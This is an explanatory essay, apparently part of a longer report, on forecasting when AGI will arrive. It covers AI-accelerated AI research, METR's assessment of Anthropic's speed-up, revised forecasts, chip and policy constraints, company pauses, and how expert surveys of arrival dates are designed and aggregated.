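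Under a constant rate, the expected wait also never gets shorter. If it starts at ten years and ten years pass without the discovery, the expected remaining wait is still ten years. A forecaster could therefore honestly say "ten years away" every year until the discovery came, although a long enough wait would be reason to suspect that the true rate is lower. For AI, the rate might also rise, because AI systems now do some of the research.

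## How AI-assisted research and deliberate delays change the pace

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, so the rate of progress over the past few years may not last. Better AI can speed up this research, while scarce chips, lost funding, new laws or a company's decision to wait can slow it down. A forecaster who extends the old trend assumes that these forces are small or cancel out.

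### When progress feeds on itself

In the strongest form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors with little human help, and each generation does so faster than the last. The speedup isn't guaranteed, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

A very simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month rises in proportion to its capability. Let r be the number of times capability doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast. The length of each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore

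2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
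| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

The outcomes differ enormously by the tenth doubling, but they are close at the start. The second doubling takes about seven months if r is 0.8 and a little over five if r is 1.2. Noise in benchmark scores could easily hide that difference.

A sudden speed-up also doesn't show that r is above 1. If new AI tools double research output overnight, progress doubles at once whatever r is. It becomes clear only later whether the gain is compounding or fading. In reality, people still do much of the research, the supply of chips grows separately, and r may fall as ideas run out.

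### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 METR sent a team into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

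The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they have risen by about 29 a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the index has no natural unit, so the ratio depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of each benchmark. Other analysis choices give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

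METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which began in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more at the start. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

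Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The public can see the index scores but must rely on METR's account for much of the rest. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

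The difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

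### A forecast revised in under three months

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. A simple calculation gives roughly the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. He had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

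They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
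| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is also the median of a small and unusual set of simulations. If an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model was probably wrong somewhere, and the simulations that matched the event may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

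METR's result also surprised the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and thinks others should have updated months earlier. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

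### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works backwards from the overall figure in three steps.

First, if the supply of chips keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. To double the total growth rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of the growth before, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

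Next, finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

then tripling the rate with no extra compute takes nine times the labour. A range of two to three becomes four to nine. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough answer is an uplift of ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside. If that kept compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year.

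Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, which appears to fit, but those figures come from informal polls in which people chose an emoji. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, so less of the speedup could be attributed to AI.

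Tadepalli also argues that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of only 10% to 12%.

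That figure is probably too low, as Tadepalli accepts. The question measured only the gain since GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 10 is large, and nobody has yet measured uplift at both companies in the same way. Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute seems stronger, because it would hold even if all Anthropic employees judged their own uplift correctly.

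### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's figures show rapid but uneven automation. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

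Uneven automation limits the overall speed-up, because the slow parts of a project soon take up most of the time. Suppose AI can do 70% of a project ten times faster, while the other 30%, such as waiting for experiments and reviewing results, takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.3. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of research activity for this kind of reason. It nevertheless said that the company was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

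Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but METR estimates that the speed-up in capabilities is about twofold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates productivity gains.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new Google model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor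 in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the total pace stays the same, because progress would have slowed without that help. Tadepalli also sees Google's return to the front of the field as evidence against a runaway lead. If internal models largely determined the speed of research, a company with weaker ones shouldn't have been able to catch up. He acknowledges that a gap between the companies' unreleased models could still exist.

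### Chips, money and law

Effective compute could grow more slowly even if AI keeps improving the algorithms. In the updated biological-anchors calculation, chips and spending multiplied effective compute by about 3.6 a year and algorithms by about 3, for a total of roughly 10.7. If the contribution from chips and spending fell to 2, the total would fall to 6, and growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take more than 15 years instead of less than 12. Algorithms would have to improve about 50% faster to make up the difference. A real speed-up from AI could therefore be invisible in the overall trend if chips became scarce at the same time.

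In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to slow progress, before counting any help from AI. So far, rising revenue has worked against such a slowdown by paying for more chips. The revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Relying on this money also makes the pace of progress depend on customers and investors, who could lose interest for reasons unrelated to the technology.

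Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement may delay Chinese models without delaying the first AGI, if an American company builds it. It could still indirectly affect when AGI arrives, since a company with a longer lead can wait with less risk of being overtaken.

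Governments can also act suddenly. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Extrapolating benchmark scores would not have predicted these actions. A sales ban doesn't necessarily stop research inside a company, but it reduces the revenue that pays for research.

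### Anthropic's six-week delay

Company policy has been just as hard to predict. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow or pause only if rival labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to call on the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI progress had sped up since the summer. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented.

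On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for anyone else. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

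Anthropic's delay may barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Rivals can keep working and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so much of the work toward the next advance continues. However, the estimate comes from a model of AI development, and the predictions of the group's previous model had just turned out to be far off.

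Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new frontier model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

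These results can't be compared directly with the two to three days, since they concern a repeated rule and a different milestone. But they do suggest that a short pause changes the date by much less than its length, unless it is repeated or covers the whole field. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is more favourable and points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

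### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can change the decisions that determine whether it comes true, an effect called reflexivity. A prediction that AGI will arrive soon may lead a government to slow development, or lead investors and rival companies to speed it up. Lifland and colleagues predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, in the same article, argued for a pause that would prevent it.

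Return to the invented forecaster who gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows development, and a 20% chance if somebody does. Suppose now that officials read the forecast, and that the chance of a slowdown equals whatever overall probability the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 70%, the true probability becomes

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

Publishing a forecast of 20% reassures everyone and raises the true probability to 60%. Only a forecast of about 47% remains correct after people have read it. If early dates mainly encouraged companies to race, publishing a forecast of early arrival would instead make early arrival more likely.

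Like a forecast, published evidence about the pace of AI progress can change that pace. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing the redacted information would have made forecasts better informed, but it might also have brought human-level AI closer.

Forecasts of AGI are also harder to grade because they can influence what happens. If a warning of early AGI leads to an effective pause, the forecast will look wrong even if it was a sound judgement of what would otherwise have happened. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by making the forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but nobody can check that forecast if a slowdown occurs.

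Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the leading companies are best placed to track it. But once a measurement can trigger new restrictions, a company has a reason to prefer the method that puts it just below the threshold. METR's own estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could do that without falsifying anything.

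## How expert opinion on arrival dates has varied

Benchmarks can't show how soon researchers will find a missing idea, or whether a government will slow AI development, so forecasters also ask experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. The median dates from surveys since 2012 run from 2040 to 2164. That range comes partly from real disagreement and partly from how researchers word their questions and combine the answers.

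### From three guesses to one year

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years for each. The other half receive three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the probability for each.

Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around t years from now is proportional to

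t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it in time. In 2023 the median answers for HLMI among people who filled in years were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits those answers well, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. But a curve with only two parameters can't fit every set of three points exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who saw a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve showed 99.98%.

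The last step is to combine the curves. Averaging the years would again let a few enormous answers dominate: the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities at each date:

combined(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline year is the one in which this combined curve crosses 50%. An analyst could also take the median probability at each date, which can give a very different answer. Here are three invented respondents:

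| Chance of arrival | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 5% | 20% | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 30% | 98% | 100% | 76% | 98% |

One expert who is confident that AI will arrive early raises the group's mean probability for the early years, and one who is confident that it will arrive late lowers the mean for later years. Such experts have little effect on the median, so it makes the group look more certain than the mean does about when AI will arrive. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked.

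He also argued that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question, and pooled the answers with equal weight. The table compares his result with the original method's result for the same 2023 answers.

| Question | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
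| Both, pooled | Median of more flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts FAOL at 2110, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.) Using the pooled figure moves the best-known date in the field from 2047 to 2073, even though the survey answers are the same. Nearly all of the difference comes from pooling and the switch to medians, and almost none from the flexible curves, which pass exactly through all three points. Adamczewski rates his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low".

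Other rules also have problems. Some statisticians recommend averaging odds geometrically, because an ordinary average barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. This method fails on the survey data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole group's figure zero. Zhang and colleagues instead drew one curve from the medians of respondents' k and θ values. When they applied this to the 2016 answers, the HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2058.

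One objection to pooling HLMI with FAOL is that if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool people who filled in years with people who filled in probabilities, although those two groups also give very different answers. He also argues that publishing the HLMI and FAOL dates separately has in practice publicised the earlier one, HLMI. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date.

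### The surveys side by side

| When | Who answered | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Invited AI specialists | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2016 | Same survey | FAOL | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 AI researchers | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
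| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2022 | Same survey | FAOL | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2023 | Same survey | FAOL | 2116 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | LEAP's AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |

Only the HLMI rows and the FAOL rows keep the same question from one survey to the next, so the last column can show changes in opinion only within those two groups. The 2012–13 date is the earliest in the table partly because the event it refers to is among the easiest. The 2019 event also looks easier than HLMI, yet its date is about the same.

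### Disagreement between people and between groups

Respondents disagree far more than a single median shows. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. On FAOL, respondents come close to splitting into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gives a probability near zero and another gives a probability near one.

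The published charts can obscure how much experts disagree. The 95% confidence interval around Grace and colleagues' combined curve shows only how precisely they know the average forecast, and it is narrow because their sample is large. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

Some of the variation is linked to where researchers studied. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that the Asia-educated group expected a 49% shorter wait. Neither team established why the two groups differ.

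The choice of respondents can affect a survey's result as much as the choice of question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The participants had volunteered to forecast AI progress, and Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. People who think AGI is near have more reason to take up safety work, and people in that field hear the arguments for early dates more often, so the result is better evidence about who took part than about when HLMI will arrive.

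Leaders of AI companies also expect AGI soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic also forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company's confidence was unclear, because some of its statements seemed to imply a probability above 50% and others something weaker. The article predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027.

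Superforecasters and AI experts made similar forecasts on the LEAP panel. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and their median dates were three years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the people AI Impacts surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists economists among them, as well as computer scientists and people from industry.

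Researchers at the far end of the range expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Some of them wrote an article for Asterisk with members of the *AI 2027* team about where the two sides agree. The sceptics expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, but both sides agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade and that AI systems could still be failing at some simple human tasks at the end of 2029.

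### The same question in two forms

AI Impacts asks half of its survey respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it will take to reach a given probability. The first group's answers consistently imply later dates. In 2023 they implied a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group. Respondents are assigned to the groups at random, so the difference can't come from who they are. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which attracted far more attention.

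The two forms of the question produced directly contradictory answers. The median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said 20 years from now, but the median respondent asked how likely it was to arrive within 20 years said 30%. For FAOL, the median answer to one form was a 50% chance within 70 years, and the median answer to the other was a 10% chance within 50 years.

A person with a settled view of the whole curve would give the same curve either way. Most respondents probably have no such view and construct an answer when asked, starting from whatever numbers are on the page. Different questions are therefore enough to explain a gap of ten or fifteen years between two surveys. But some of the differences, such as the one between safety specialists and other researchers, are much too large for wording to explain. The purist's conclusion that Adamczewski mentions,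 that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable" and that experts can't properly be said to disagree about it, therefore goes too far.

### How opinion has moved

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly changed, going from 2061 to 2060. It then dropped to 2047 in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The FAOL date fell further over the same period, by 48 years, but both expected waits shrank by about the same proportion, a little over a third.

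The researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their forecasts for human-level AI. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The researchers may have concluded that general systems would make the individual tasks less important. Or they may have had so little basis for their long-range forecasts that one eventful year was enough to change them.

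Differences between one survey and the next can reflect changes in who answers as well as changes of mind. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by going back in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them across both surveys. As a group, these 49 had moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, even though the 2019 researchers expected several nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The change wasn't statistically significant and may be noise, but it gives some reason to doubt that experts were steadily moving towards earlier dates before 2022.

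Metaculus users brought their forecasts forward earlier, and by more years, than the surveyed researchers did. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for the stronger kind of AGI fell from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023, and was again about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus users can revise a forecast at any time, while a survey records opinion once and may be published a year or two later.

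The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly in LEAP, so it can track how individuals' forecasts change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Despite nine months of fast AI progress, the experts' average rose by only 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

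### Converting LEAP's 2050

To turn LEAP's conditional 2050 into an overall median, let F(t) be the chance of arrival by year t given arrival before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. The overall chance is 0.8 × F(t), and the median is the year in which

0.8 × F(t) = 0.5, so F(t) = 0.625

The experts put F at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. The target of 62.5% is halfway between those, so a straight line would reach it in mid-2057. The curve is probably flattening by then, because the experts allow 11 years for the previous 25 points and 15 years for these, so F would reach the target slightly earlier, in roughly 2057. With the same conversion, the experts' 25% for 2039 becomes an overall chance of 20%.

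The result is approximate because it combines two medians that may belong to different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Overall median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2060 | 2060 |
| B | 80% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| C | 50% | 2040 | 2100 |

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as in LEAP, and combining them gives 2057. But the median of the three experts' own overall dates is 2060. The error could be larger with more unusual combinations of answers, and calculating it would require the individual responses.

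The panelists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and predictions about other people's opinions are easy to misreport. For example, a forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid may be nearly sure that rapid progress won't happen, so it would be wrong to report that forecast as a 30% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after a reader found an error of this general kind in the report's account of a different question, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

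### One team's dates from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts more often than any survey could. It began with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI research automates itself during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, including the timing, and then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He recalls giving the AI systems' particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. When the team wrote the scenario, its median forecasts for AGI were already somewhat later than 2027, according to a note added in November 2025.

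| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Somewhat after 2027 | Somewhat after 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

By the start of 2026, forecast arrival dates had moved later. The AI Futures Project disputed some reports about this, including a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In April the dates moved earlier, and Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in their update that they had said they would revise in both directions.

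Lifland's August changes were small, about half a year. His November change, which followed METR's findings at Anthropic, was much larger. Between January and November, his forecast moved at least four years earlier, even though he and his colleagues were by then forecasting a more demanding milestone. A little of this shift may be because the team's forecasts explicitly excluded deliberate slowdowns from August onward.

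Forecasters should revise as often as new evidence warrants, and a team that publishes every change lets readers check its revisions. But a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't go in a foreseeable direction, because anyone who expects to raise a probability next month has reason to raise it now. The team's dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only mild evidence that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

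Other well-known commentators revised their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's findings, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. They were all reacting to the same report and to one another, so their revisions aren't independent evidence.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

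Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have argued about timelines for years, and the gap between them has narrowed mostly because Erdil has moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. In 2023, when Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI, both estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. According to *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years and Erdil's was 40. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the same discussion, said 13. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

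Erdil and Kokotajlo debated again in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Full automation is harder to achieve than automating 99% of remote jobs, but his date for it is more than twenty years earlier than the one he gave in 2023 for remote jobs. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, the year he had earlier given for remote jobs.

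Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Both said this wasn't a huge difference, and in terms of evidence they are right. A probability of 20% means odds of one to four, and 50% means even odds, so a single finding that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to about 50%. They also agreed that a civilisation facing either probability needs a serious plan.

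*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose poster had not listened to the recording, covers an earlier conversation in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, and his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. The summary traces their disagreement to different views on whether acting competently over long stretches is a much harder problem than mastering specialised skills. If it is, we can infer little from AI's skill at proofs and programs about when it could run a business. Erdil's predictions for 2027 fit that outlook. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be impressive but far short of superintelligence.

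### Who answers, and what they know

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. A reader of an AI Impacts post objected that people who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened it, and would have answered differently. With a rate that low, even a moderate difference matters. If respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and everyone else would have said 40%, the true average would be

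0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. The organisers paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without strong opinions would also take part. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The differences between respondents and non-respondents that AI Impacts could measure would, if anything, make the survey's dates too late, because people who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

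These checks are fairly convincing on whether alarmed people flooded the survey, but they can't detect a difference in opinion unrelated to gender, education or an interest in risk. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had published less influential work. The skew toward universities may matter more now, because the people who know most about the strongest unreleased models work at a few companies.

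People who work at AI companies have reasons to name early dates. A chief executive who predicts AGI within a few years makes the company look like a better investment, which also benefits employees who hold shares. But someone who already expects AGI soon is also more likely to want a job at a company trying to build it, so it is hard to tell whether the job influenced the belief. Independent forecasters face similar pressures. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down, and an early date makes that case more urgent. An academic whose field has little to do with language models may have an interest in predicting a later date.

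Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that insiders' forecasts still deserve some weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen, so the fact that some do think so must count in favour. It counts only slightly, because companies with thousands of employees will always include a few people who expect almost any given outcome.

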